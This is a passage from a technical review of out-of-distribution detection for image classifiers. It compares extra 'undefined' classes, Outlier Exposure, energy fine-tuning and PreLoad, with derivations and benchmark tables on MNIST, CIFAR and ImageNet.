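|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 84.2 | 92.6 | 46.8 | 85.8 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 88.3 | 95.2 | 73.3 | 91.8 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 79.4 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 90.5 | 91.2 |

Part of the Bayesian networks' advantage may come from their higher accuracy. But accuracy cannot easily explain the result with 5,000 digits, where it differed by less than one point while AUROC differed by 16. On CIFAR-10, where both networks could draw on ImageNet, the advantage nearly disappeared. Mutual information, which is supposed to measure the epistemic part of the uncertainty, reached an AUROC of only 68.7% there. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simple prior they used for those networks.

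Small datasets are common in medicine, where Kristiadi and colleagues say it is unclear how to obtain suitable training outliers. A hospital with a few hundred labelled scans and no outliers could still use Bayesian averaging.

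## What the extra class estimates, compared with uniform targets and energy scores

An undefined class makes each outlier one more labelled training example, so what the class's probability means depends on the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideally trained network would output for any input under this method, Outlier Exposure, and a training method based on the energy score. All three estimate whether an input comes from the training classes and, if so, which class it belongs to, but they combine the two estimates differently to rank inputs.

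### The ideal undefined probability

Suppose a network cannot tell 100 of its training examples apart, and 60 of them carry the label "cat", 10 "dog" and 30 "undefined". The network has to give all 100 the same probabilities, and its loss is lowest when these match the shares of the labels: 60%, 10% and 30%. More generally, let $t_k$ be the true share of label k among training examples at input x, and let $q_k$ be the probability that the network gives it. The expected loss at x is

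$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}t_k\log q_k=-\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}t_k\log t_k+\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}t_k\log\frac{t_k}{q_k}$$

The network cannot change the sum that contains only $t_k$. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when every $q_k$ equals $t_k$.

Write "in" for examples of the training classes and "out" for outliers. The ideal network then outputs

$$P(k\mid x)=P(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{in}),\qquad P(\text{undefined}\mid x)=1-P(\text{in}\mid x)$$

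In the example, $P(\text{in}\mid x)$ is 70%, and an image from the training classes has a six in seven chance of being a cat. Bayes' rule turns the undefined probability into odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{undefined}\mid x)}{1-P(\text{undefined}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{out})}{P(\text{in})}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid\text{out})}{p(x\mid\text{in})}$$

The first fraction is the ratio of outliers to ordinary images in the training set. The second is the density of $x$ among the training outliers divided by its density among images of the training classes. In the softmax, the logarithm of these odds is $u(x)-S(x)$, the undefined logit minus the energy score of the K classes. Training therefore pushes that difference towards the log density ratio plus a constant.

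### Why it does not measure strangeness

The ideal undefined probability is a ratio of densities, so it can be low even for an input that is extremely rare in both the in-distribution data and the outliers. Suppose an ink drawing of a cat has a density of $10^{-20}$ among the photographs of cats and dogs and $10^{-22}$ among the outliers. If training uses equal numbers of photographs and outliers, the drawing's ideal undefined probability is about 1%, although nothing like it appears in either group. An everyday photograph that is equally common in both groups gets 50%. If an input has zero density in both, the ratio is zero divided by zero, and the loss doesn't constrain the network's output.

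For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as its only outliers. The undefined class separated new house numbers from CIFAR-10 images perfectly. Yet at the cutoff that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted every image of uniform random noise, which a person would find much stranger than a house number. When the training classes were CIFAR-100, the AUROC for noise was 24.5%, so the network usually ranked noise as more in-distribution than real test images.

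Uniform noise works badly in practice as the training outliers, although in theory it brings the estimate closer to a general measure. Every possible image has the same density under such noise, so the ratio depends only on how rare the image is among the training classes. But a network can separate photographs from noise without learning anything that distinguishes one kind of photograph from another. A network trained to tell CIFAR-10 images from noise had an average AUROC of 45.9% on seven other sets of outliers, slightly worse than guessing. PixelCNN++, which estimates the density of images directly, averaged 57.1% but scored only 7.1% on house numbers, because it gave most of them a higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

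Varied photographs are therefore a better choice, and what a network learns from them can carry over to very different inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a classifier of house numbers, using ordinary photographs as outliers. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of a set of icons that included emojis, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.3% of house numbers, down from 11.4% without Outlier Exposure. Such success depends on how the network extrapolates, and the density ratio does not guarantee it.

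Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, derived an upper bound on a detector's error that separates these influences. Some terms shrink as the detector learns to recognise its training outliers. Another term measures how badly a detector that is ideal for those outliers could still do on those encountered in use, and only a more varied set of training outliers reduces it, not further training. An upper bound cannot show that any particular detector will fail, but many functions that agree on the training outliers can disagree elsewhere.

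### Correcting for base rates

The experimenter chooses the ratio of outliers to ordinary images in training, and users rarely meet outliers in the same proportion. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight in the loss, so their undefined probabilities are correct only if half of all inputs in use are outliers. For any other share, the user can multiply the network's odds by a correction:

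$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds from the network}\times\frac{P_{\text{use}}(\text{out})/P_{\text{use}}(\text{in})}{P_{\text{train}}(\text{out})/P_{\text{train}}(\text{in})}$$

A probability of 90% for the undefined class means odds of 9 to 1. If outliers made up half the training data but make up only 1% of inputs in use, correcting for the difference multiplies the odds by 1/99. The odds fall to about 0.09 to 1, which is a probability of about 8%.

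Counting inputs gives the same answer. Suppose 9 in every 1,000 outliers produce an output of about 90%, as does 1 in every 1,000 images of the training classes. If 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are outliers, 9 outliers and 99 ordinary images produce that output. A system that rejected all 108 would wrongly reject the 99 ordinary images, which are about 92% of the total.

In the softmax, the correction subtracts log 99, or about 4.6, from the undefined logit. It has the same effect on the odds as the parameter c in Wang and Aitchison's model, but a user can apply it after training. Every input's odds change by the same factor, so the ranking by undefined probability stays the same. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this ranking, so they cannot be used to detect that a network's undefined probabilities are far too high for the setting in which people use it.

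The correction changes only the outliers' share and keeps the density ratio, so it assumes that outliers in use resemble the training outliers. If the training outliers were house numbers and users photograph radios, the network has never estimated the relevant ratio, and changing the share cannot supply it. *AP-OOD* (2026), which describes a detector that can train on the same "in" or "out" classification, notes that training outliers seldom fully represent those met in use.

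### Outlier Exposure and three scores

Outlier Exposure trains on outliers with the loss that Zhang and LeCun called uniform prescription. Hendrycks and colleagues multiply this loss by a weight λ, which is 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and add it to the ordinary cross-entropy. In most of their image experiments, they fine-tuned a trained classifier for ten epochs and then rejected inputs whose maximum softmax probability fell below a threshold. With Tiny Images as the outliers, the average FPR95 (here the share of ordinary images flagged) fell from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100.

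The ideal output follows from the same argument as before. Each outlier now counts as 1/K of an example of every class, so the 30 outliers among the 100 indistinguishable examples count as 15 cats and 15 dogs. The network should answer 75% cat and 25% dog. In general,

$$p(k\mid x)=P(\text{in}\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-P(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

where λ takes the place of the ratio of outliers to ordinary images in training.

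There are now three natural scores for ranking inputs, each higher for more familiar ones:

$$s_1=P(\text{in}\mid x),\qquad s_2=P(\text{in}\mid x)\max_k P(k\mid x,\text{in}),\qquad s_3=s_2+\frac{1-P(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

In a network with an undefined class, $s_1$ is one minus the undefined probability, and $s_2$ is the largest probability of any training class. The maximum softmax probability after Outlier Exposure is $s_3$. A user can also compute $s_3$ from a network with an undefined class by adding an equal share of the undefined probability to each of the K training classes and taking the largest result.

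The scores can differ on which of two inputs is more familiar. Suppose there are ten classes. Input A very probably belongs to one of them, but it is unclear which. Input B has an even chance of being an outlier, but if it isn't one, its class is obvious.

| | Input A | Input B | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of coming from the training classes ($s_1$) | 0.90 | 0.50 | A |
| Largest class probability, if it does | 0.50 | 0.88 | – |
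| $s_2$ | 0.45 | 0.44 | A |
| $s_3$ | 0.46 | 0.49 | B |

Dividing up the undefined probability adds 0.05 to B's score but only 0.01 to A's, which reverses their order. The addition is at most 1/K, so $s_2$ and $s_3$ are nearly identical when there are many classes. With 100 classes and the other numbers unchanged, $s_3$ would be 0.451 for A and 0.445 for B, and A would again come first.

If outliers in use have the same distribution as the training outliers, $s_1$ is the best possible score. In that case, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other score accepts fewer outliers while accepting the same share of ordinary images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors for photographs of plant diseases, calls an explicit outlier class an "upper bound of sorts" when the outliers are known in advance.

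The score $s_2$ is not optimal in that sense, but it depends less on the choice of training outliers. The base rate of outliers can also change how $s_2$ ranks inputs, but not how $s_1$ ranks them. Correcting A and B for a 1% share of outliers raises their probabilities of coming from the training classes to 0.999 and 0.99. Their $s_2$ scores become 0.50 and 0.87, so B now ranks first. When outliers are very rare, $s_2$ is almost the same as the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

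### Coins and poker chips

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a hypothetical task that Outlier Exposure cannot solve. A network has to tell from a photograph which country issued a one-euro coin. One side has a national design, the other is the same in every country, and half of the photographs show the common side. The training outliers are poker chips.

With 20 countries, the correct prediction for a coin's common side is 5% for each country. Outlier Exposure also trains the network to predict 5% for each country when it sees a poker chip, so the maximum softmax probability cannot separate coins from chips, even though a person easily could. With an undefined class, the network can instead learn an undefined probability near one for chips and near zero for coins. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ then separate them, provided that the undefined probability for chips is high enough to push $s_2$ below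 5%. Computing $s_3$ from the same network removes this advantage, because sharing out the undefined probability among the countries brings the chips back to about 5%.

A tied extra logit has the same weakness as Outlier Exposure in this task. Annotators who saw only the common side would guess different countries, so Wang and Aitchison's formula would treat the coin as undefined.

### Energy fine-tuning

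Liu and colleagues also used outliers to train the energy score. Their loss adds a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy when the energy score $S(x)$ of a training image falls below an upper target a, or when that of an outlier rises above a lower target b. In both cases the penalty is the square of the shortfall or excess. For an input that could belong to either group, the expected penalty between the two targets is

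$$P(\text{in}\mid x)\,\big(a-S(x)\big)^2+\big(1-P(\text{in}\mid x)\big)\,\big(S(x)-b\big)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$S(x)=b+P(\text{in}\mid x)\,(a-b)$$

With targets of 20 and 10, an input with a 90% probability of coming from the training classes should have an energy score of 19, and one with a 50% probability should have a score of 15. The score rises linearly with $P(\text{in}\mid x)$, so ideal energy fine-tuning ranks inputs exactly as $s_1$ does. The penalty also need not conflict with the cross-entropy, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit.

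An undefined class with its logit fixed at zero produces a different curve. The same two inputs should have energy scores of 2.2 and 0, which are the log odds that they came from the training classes. These scores rank the inputs in the same order, as would a plain two-way classifier trained to tell ordinary images from outliers.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built such a two-way classifier into an ordinary network as a separate output that uses the same features as the K class logits. This shared discriminator can learn from ordinary images that have no class label. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, it accepted 28.4% of outliers at the usual cutoff, against 86.4% for Outlier Exposure, mostly because Outlier Exposure used only the labelled tenth. An undefined class could also learn from unlabelled images, although Bitterwolf and colleagues say it cannot use them directly.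 Training could maximise $\log(1-P(\text{undefined}\mid x))$, the log-probability that such an image belongs to some training class.

### Five settings with matched training

Equal rankings in theory may not produce equal results in practice, because the theory assumes ideal networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore compared Outlier Exposure and the undefined class using the same network design, training schedule and outliers. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pairing each once with OpenImages (nearly nine million photographs) and once with Tiny Images as the outliers. In a fifth setting, the training classes were nine groups of ImageNet animals and the outliers were the rest of ImageNet. The table gives the FPR95 (here the share of outliers accepted), averaged over test sets not seen in training.

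| Training classes and outliers | Plain classifier | Outlier Exposure | Undefined class, $s_1$ | Undefined class, $s_2$ | Undefined class, $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 53.01 | 15.20 | 18.83 | 16.52 | 16.63 |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 67.57 | 35.03 | 31.14 | 33.32 | 33.36 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 64.62 | 8.27 | 7.47 | 7.42 | 7.49 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 82.26 | 34.89 | 34.79 | 35.86 | 35.91 |
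| ImageNet animals, other ImageNet | 36.71 | 4.26 | 4.22 | 4.77 | 4.73 |
| Average | 60.83 | 19.53 | 19.29 | 19.58 | 19.62 |

Every method that trained on outliers did far better than the plain classifier, and their averages were within 0.33 points of one another. The shared discriminator did slightly better, at 18.89 alone and 18.35 when combined with the class probabilities to give $s_2$. Accuracy on the training classes barely differed.

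Much of the benefit came from shared features. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained the two-way classifier as a separate network, its average on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages worsened from 19.56 to 23.49 (lower is better). The shared network's class logits also detected outliers better than a plain classifier did, at 29.34 against 53.01. The loss on those logits never included an outlier, but learning to recognise outliers had changed the features from which the network computed them.

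### CIFAR-100 as unseen outliers

The averages combine results that differ greatly between test sets. The next table gives the same measure for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages as the outliers.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | New OpenImages photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 47.87 | 60.43 | 63.71 |
| Outlier Exposure ($s_3$) | 9.58 | 54.05 | 3.46 |
| Undefined class, $s_1$ | 2.36 | 72.00 | 0.05 |
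| Undefined class, $s_2$ | 7.51 | 55.16 | 1.65 |
| Energy fine-tuning ($s_1$) | 10.39 | 65.60 | 1.44 |
| Shared discriminator ($s_1$) | 4.65 | 77.50 | 0.04 |

On CIFAR-100 images, the undefined probability did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. So did energy fine-tuning and the shared discriminator, which ideally produce the same ranking. The result was consistent across five training runs, in which $s_1$ averaged 73.0 and $s_2$ averaged 55.4, and each varied by less than two points.

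The density ratio explains the failure. The undefined class learned to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages almost perfectly, but some of the differences it learned may have had little to do with the objects in the pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if two collections have been shrunk by different methods, a network can separate them by the traces of shrinking alone and learns nothing useful about other outliers. They avoided that cue, but the collections still differ in which subjects they show and how they frame them. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so in those respects its images are much more like CIFAR-10's than like those in OpenImages.

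Suppose the network gives a CIFAR-100 photograph of a wolf a 95% probability of coming from the training classes and, if it does, a 60% probability of being a dog. Suppose these probabilities are 97% and 98% for a photograph of a real dog. The two photographs have nearly the same $s_1$, but $s_2$ is 0.57 for the wolf and 0.95 for the dog, because $s_2$ also uses the class probabilities, which contain evidence missing from the density ratio.

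On CIFAR-100, $s_1$ fell to 24.75 when the training outliers came from Tiny Images, the source of both CIFAR datasets. A plain classifier scored 62.91, and $s_2$ was only slightly better than $s_1$ at 24.13. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from the training outliers, but many similar ones remained, so the test outliers closely resembled the training outliers. This supports the explanation, but it also makes the low figure weak evidence of performance on truly unfamiliar images.

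Class probabilities do not always help. With CIFAR-100 as the training classes, OpenImages as the training outliers and house numbers as the test outliers, $s_1$ accepted 11.6% of outliers and $s_2$ accepted 37.1%. The network often splits its probability between similar classes among the hundred, so many CIFAR-100 images have a low $s_2$. A cutoff low enough to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 images also accepts many house numbers that $s_1$ rejects. When the test outliers were CIFAR-10 images, the same network accepted 93.9% of them with $s_1$ and 84.5% with $s_2$, both worse than a plain classifier's 80.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when the user does not know what outliers to expect, which seems reasonable because its failures were milder.

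### Extra class or uniform target

Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2018 that classifiers with an extra reject class were "not as competitive" as K-class networks scored by their uncertainty, even when both were trained on outliers. They gave no figures for the reject class in that discussion. Thulasidasan and colleagues later favoured the extra class, as did Kristiadi and colleagues for Bayesian networks.

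The choice of score may account for part of the disagreement. Comparisons between Outlier Exposure and an undefined class usually change both the training target and the score, with Outlier Exposure using $s_3$ and the undefined class using $s_1$. In the five repeated runs by Bitterwolf and colleagues with OpenImages, such a comparison would favour Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 (15.5 against 19.2, where lower is better) and the undefined class on CIFAR-100 (31.1 against 35.2). When both methods use $s_3$, the figures are 15.5 for Outlier Exposure and 16.0 for the undefined class on CIFAR-10, and 35.2 and 35.6 on CIFAR-100. These gaps are no larger than the variation between runs, so the training target itself made almost no difference.

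Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that uniform targets have a flaw they call over-softening. In their example, a network learns to classify cats, dogs and trucks, and trains on school buses as outliers. A bus resembles a truck more than a cat, but the uniform target assigns equal probabilities to all three. Each training step on a bus narrows the gap between any two logits in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, so training erases the resemblance from the network's outputs.

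Their method replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature above one before the softmax. Suppose the network gives an image of a bus logits of 4 for truck and 1 each for cat and dog, which makes the probability of truck 91%. At a temperature of 2, the target is 69% for truck and 15% for each of the others, whereas Outlier Exposure would use 33% for each class. The network learns the temperature during training, and the value usually settled between 1.5 and 2.

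Their mathematical case is weaker than the example. Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gap between the network's average confidence on ordinary images and on outliers, and they conclude that too much softening narrows that gap. But if confidence on ordinary images stays the same, the limit is highest when the predicted probabilities for every outlier are split evenly across the classes. Their argument therefore depends on softening also harming the training classes, for example if softening the predictions for buses makes the network less sure about trucks. Such harm is plausible, but the theorem does not establish it.

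They also tested OCL, a method with an explicit outlier class. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the 95% cutoff. ImageNet-200 has 200 ImageNet classes.

| Training classes | Outliers | Outlier Exposure | Extra class (OCL) | Softened targets (AOE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 19.8 | 22.6 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 13.1 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
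| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.2 | 34.3 | 33.1 |

Softened targets did best in every row. The extra class beat Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 but lost to it on CIFAR-10. By AUROC, the extra class beat Outlier Exposure in five of the six rows and beat softened targets in two.

A classifier with an undefined class does not need to soften the probabilities of its other classes. It can give the bus 90% for "undefined" and 9% for truck, so if over-softening were the main problem with Outlier Exposure, the extra class should have done better on every test. Another test by Wan and colleagues also suggests that resemblance is only part of the explanation. They gave outliers random soft labels, which contain no information about what the images look like. On far outliers for CIFAR-100, this alone lowered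 the figure from 54.8 to 50.2, about half of the improvement from softened targets, although results varied by several points between runs. The improvement also depended on the network. With a Wide ResNet, softened targets lowered Outlier Exposure's figure on the same test only from 36.3 to 35.0.

In the same results, CIFAR-100 networks detected near outliers better than far ones, the reverse of what the names suggest. The density ratio probably explains this, because the training outliers and one of the two sets of near outliers both came from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, though from different classes.

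*DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compares several training methods on CIFAR-100 with two sets of training outliers: 300,000 pictures from Tiny Images, and ImageNet-RC, a variant of ImageNet. NTOM, the method that uses an undefined class, trains on outliers that are difficult for the network. The figures are the shares of outliers accepted, averaged over six test sets.

| Method | Tiny Images | ImageNet-RC |
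|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 47.1 | 10.0 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 37.7 | 9.4 |
| Undefined class (NTOM) | 50.2 | 8.0 |
| Shared discriminator | 39.9 | 7.6 |

The undefined class was the worst of the four methods with one set of outliers and the second best with the other. Energy fine-tuning did best with Tiny Images, but its accuracy on the training classes was 68.7%, about six points below the rest. With ImageNet-RC, all four methods accepted almost none of the images in two test sets of resized photographs, possibly because the training outliers had similar traces of resizing. Methods trained with the same outliers differed by at most 12.5 points, while changing the outliers changed each method's result by 28 to 42 points.

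## An extra logit that grows away from the training data

For an input unlike anything in the training data, the undefined probability depends on how the network extrapolates. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that ReLU networks, a very common kind, extrapolate in straight lines, which almost always makes them extremely confident far enough from the data. The PreLoad method (2024) gives the undefined class a logit that curves upwards, so it eventually overtakes the others.

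### Straight lines and rising confidence

A ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. In any region of input space where no ReLU in the network switches on or off, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. There are finitely many such regions, and each is convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it.

Multiply all the pixel values of an image x by a growing factor α. The result moves along a straight line away from the all-zero image, crosses a limited number of boundaries, and then stays in one region for good. From there on, the logits are

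$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that region. Suppose the cat logit is $2\alpha+1$ and the dog logit is $1.5\alpha+3$. The gap between them is $0.5\alpha-2$, so the probability of cat is 95.3% at α = 10 and 99.97% at α = 20. Nothing about the input has become more like a cat.

The theorem states that if no two classes share the same $v_k$ in any region, then for almost every x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as α grows. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak, since a normally trained network is unlikely to have two identical rows of weights by accident. Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't change the limit, because a larger α cancels its effect.

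The distances need not be enormous. When Hein and colleagues multiplied noise images by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, the median factor was 8.1. They then trained a network to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise, including the most confidently classified variations they could find near each noise image. This raised the median to 45.3 but could not stop the network from becoming this confident at larger factors.

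The theorem covers only ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the outputs of a network using GELU, a smooth alternative, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit grows on one side and flattens out on the other.

Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from every training example, these functions approach zero, so the logits do too, and the class probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

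### Why a free extra logit may lose

A free extra logit has its own learned weights, but it is still a linear function of the network's features, so the theorem still applies with K + 1 logits. One of them will dominate, but not necessarily the undefined one.

If we include an undefined logit of $1.8\alpha+5$ alongside the cat and dog logits above, then at α = 10 the cat, dog and undefined logits are 21, 18 and 23, and the undefined probability is 87.6%. At α = 50, the cat logit is 101 and the undefined logit is 95, so the classifier assigns a probability of 99.8% to cat and no longer rejects the input, even though it is further from the data. Training outliers with normal pixel values constrain the logits only where those outliers lie, and even a small difference in slope matters after multiplication by 10,000.

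The other undefined logits are no safer. A fixed logit dominates only if all K class logits fall. A tied logit based on Wang and Aitchison's annotators always fails in this limit, because once one class has a probability near 1, the formula gives a high probability that the annotators agree. The energy score rises with the largest logit, so a far-away input usually scores as strongly in-distribution.

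### Squaring the features

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, introduced PreLoad, short for "Producing Larger Logits away from Data". Let $G_1(x),\dots,G_d(x)$ be the features that the network passes to its last layer. The K class logits are weighted sums of these features, as usual. The undefined logit is a weighted sum of their squares:

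$$f_k(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{kj}\,G_j(x)+b_k,\qquad u(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{d}\omega_j\,G_j(x)^2+b_u,\qquad \omega_j>0$$

The network keeps each $\omega_j$ positive by computing it as the exponential of an unrestricted number. The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images plus λ times the cross-entropy on outliers, which are labelled "undefined".

Squares grow faster than the features themselves. Write $\lVert G\rVert$ for the overall size of the features, the square root of the sum of their squares, and $\omega_{\min}$ for the smallest undefined weight. A class logit can be at most $\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert+b_k$, while the undefined logit is at least $\omega_{\min}\lVert G\rVert^2+b_u$. Therefore

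$$u(x)-f_k(x)\;\ge\;\omega_{\min}\lVert G\rVert^2-\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert G\rVert+b_u-b_k$$

However small $\omega_{\min}$ is, the first term eventually outweighs the second.

For example, suppose the features have size $g$, the largest class logit is $3g$ and the undefined logit is $0.1g^2-5$. The table gives the probability of the undefined class, considering only these two logits.

| Feature size g | Class logit | Undefined logit | Undefined probability |
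|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 30 | 5 | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 90 | 85 | 0.7% |
| 31.6 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 51% |
| 33 | 99 | 103.9 | 99.3% |
| 100 | 300 | 995 | over 99.9% |

The probability of the undefined class rises sharply at about g = 31.6 and overtakes that of the other classes. If training had shrunk the weight from 0.1 to 0.001, the crossing would be at about g = 3,000. The argument guarantees that a crossing exists, but it may be far from the data.

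### What the two theorems guarantee

Rashid and colleagues prove a weak result for any network and a stronger one for ReLU networks. The weak result is that no training class's probability tends to 1 as the input grows, provided only that the last layer's weights and constants are finite. The probability can still stay very close to 1. If the features in the example never exceeded a size of 10, the class could keep a 25-point lead over the undefined logit however large the input became, with a probability of about 99.999999999%.

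The stronger result assumes that the features come from a ReLU network and that no two features have the same linear part in any linear region. For almost every input, "undefined" then becomes the most probable label as the input grows, and the proof shows that its probability tends to 1. The assumption about linear parts is stricter than necessary, and ReLU layers often break it by switching off several features at once, which makes their linear parts all zero. The argument only needs one feature to keep growing, because the square of that feature lifts the undefined logit above the rest. It fails only in directions where every feature stops changing.

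### Inputs scaled by 10,000

Rashid and colleagues tested this with two kinds of far-away input: uniform noise multiplied by 10,000, and unscaled noise plus a step of length 10,000 in a random direction. They trained each method five times from scratch, using 300,000 varied images as outliers for the methods that needed them. The table gives the FPR95 (here the share of far-away inputs accepted), with standard errors for the free logit.

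| Training classes | Outlier Exposure, scaled noise | Outlier Exposure, random direction | Free logit, scaled noise | Free logit, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 56.6 | 99.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 ± 22.5 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| SVHN | 99.4 | 85.4 | 80.0 ± 20.0 | 80.0 ± 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 ± 20.0 | 40.0 ± 24.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 ± 20.0 | 20.0 ± 20.0 |

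PreLoad scored 0 in all ten tests. Energy fine-tuning scored 100 in eight of them and did better only on Fashion-MNIST.

The free logit's average of 20 on CIFAR-10 comes from one network that accepted every input and four that accepted none. With five runs, no other results give an average of 20 and a standard error of 20. Similarly, an average of 40 with a standard error of 24.5 means that two of the five networks failed completely. This matches the theory that one logit dominates far from the data, and that which one depends on chance in training. The dominant logit can also depend on direction, since the MNIST networks caught all the scaled noise but almost none of the inputs displaced in random directions.

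Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the features of an ordinary network and rejects inputs with a low density. Like PreLoad, it passed this test, scoring 0 throughout, but it was much weaker on realistic images.

### Ordinary images

The more realistic comparison tested each network on six sets of outliers, all with normal pixel values. For CIFAR-10, these were the same kinds as in the tests by Kristiadi and colleagues. The table gives the average FPR95.

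| Training classes | Ordinary network | Density of features | Outlier Exposure | Free logit | PreLoad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.9 | 47.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70.6 | 35.1 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 23.7 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.1 | 38.0 | 11.7 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |

PreLoad and the free logit score nearly the same on most rows, so squaring the features makes little difference here. PreLoad's small lead on CIFAR-100 comes from smooth noise, where it scored 24.2 against the free logit's 44.1. Without that test set, the free logit would lead by 24.1 to 26.2. On MNIST, PreLoad accepted 29.7% of handwritten letters and the free logit accepted 17.0%. The CIFAR comparisons may slightly favor PreLoad, because Rashid and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay there but used standard settings for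 the free logit.

Both methods lost accuracy on the training classes. An ordinary CIFAR-100 network classified 77.3% of test images correctly, compared with 73.6% for the free logit and 71.9% for PreLoad. Adding PreLoad to a trained network and training for a few more passes preserved most of the accuracy, at 76.8%, but raised the FPR95 from 25.9 to 39.5. Doing the same on CIFAR-10 doubled the FPR95 from 6.0 to 12.0.

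### Calibration on corrupted images

Rashid and colleagues also used CIFAR-10-C to check whether an undefined class harms calibration on corrupted images, as Kristiadi and colleagues had warned. As corruption became more severe, calibration error grew most for the ordinary network, followed by the free logit and energy fine-tuning. Outlier Exposure was best calibrated, with fine-tuned PreLoad just behind. On handwritten digits rotated by more than 30 degrees, fine-tuned PreLoad had the lowest error.

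Rashid and colleagues take this as evidence that a carefully designed extra class can be well calibrated when the images change. But the reason may be the low weight they gave outliers rather than the squared features. When fine-tuning PreLoad on CIFAR-10, they used a weight of 0.02, compared with 1 when training from scratch. By the base-rate formula, this lowers the ideal odds of "undefined" by a factor of 50. For a blurred cat, an undefined probability of 40% would fall to about 1.3%, leaving nearly all the probability for the training classes. A free logit fine-tuned with the same low weight might have done just as well, but they did not include one.

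Calibration differed between versions even on clean CIFAR-10 images. The expected calibration error was 10.6 for the ordinary network, 15.2 for the free logit trained from scratch, 11.9 for PreLoad trained from scratch, and 8.1 for fine-tuned PreLoad.

### Whether unfamiliar images have large features

PreLoad's undefined logit rises with the size of the features, which helps only if outliers have larger features than ordinary images, and often they don't. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that features in the later layers tended to shrink as digits were rotated further or more noise was added to photographs. Much as in the account by Pearce and colleagues, the network responds weakly to an unfamiliar image. The signal fades from layer to layer, so the network's constants increasingly determine the output.

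As inputs became less familiar, predictions across eight image and text datasets moved towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For an ordinary classifier, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so confidence falls. Exceptions included images altered to fool the network.

When features are small, the squared terms in PreLoad's logit are close to zero, so the logit is roughly the constant $b_u$. In the worked example, the undefined probability is 0.7% when g is zero. Training can correct this low probability by raising the constant. If the constant were +5 instead of −5, the undefined logit would be the larger one below g = 1.8 and above g = 28.2, leaving the range between for the training classes.

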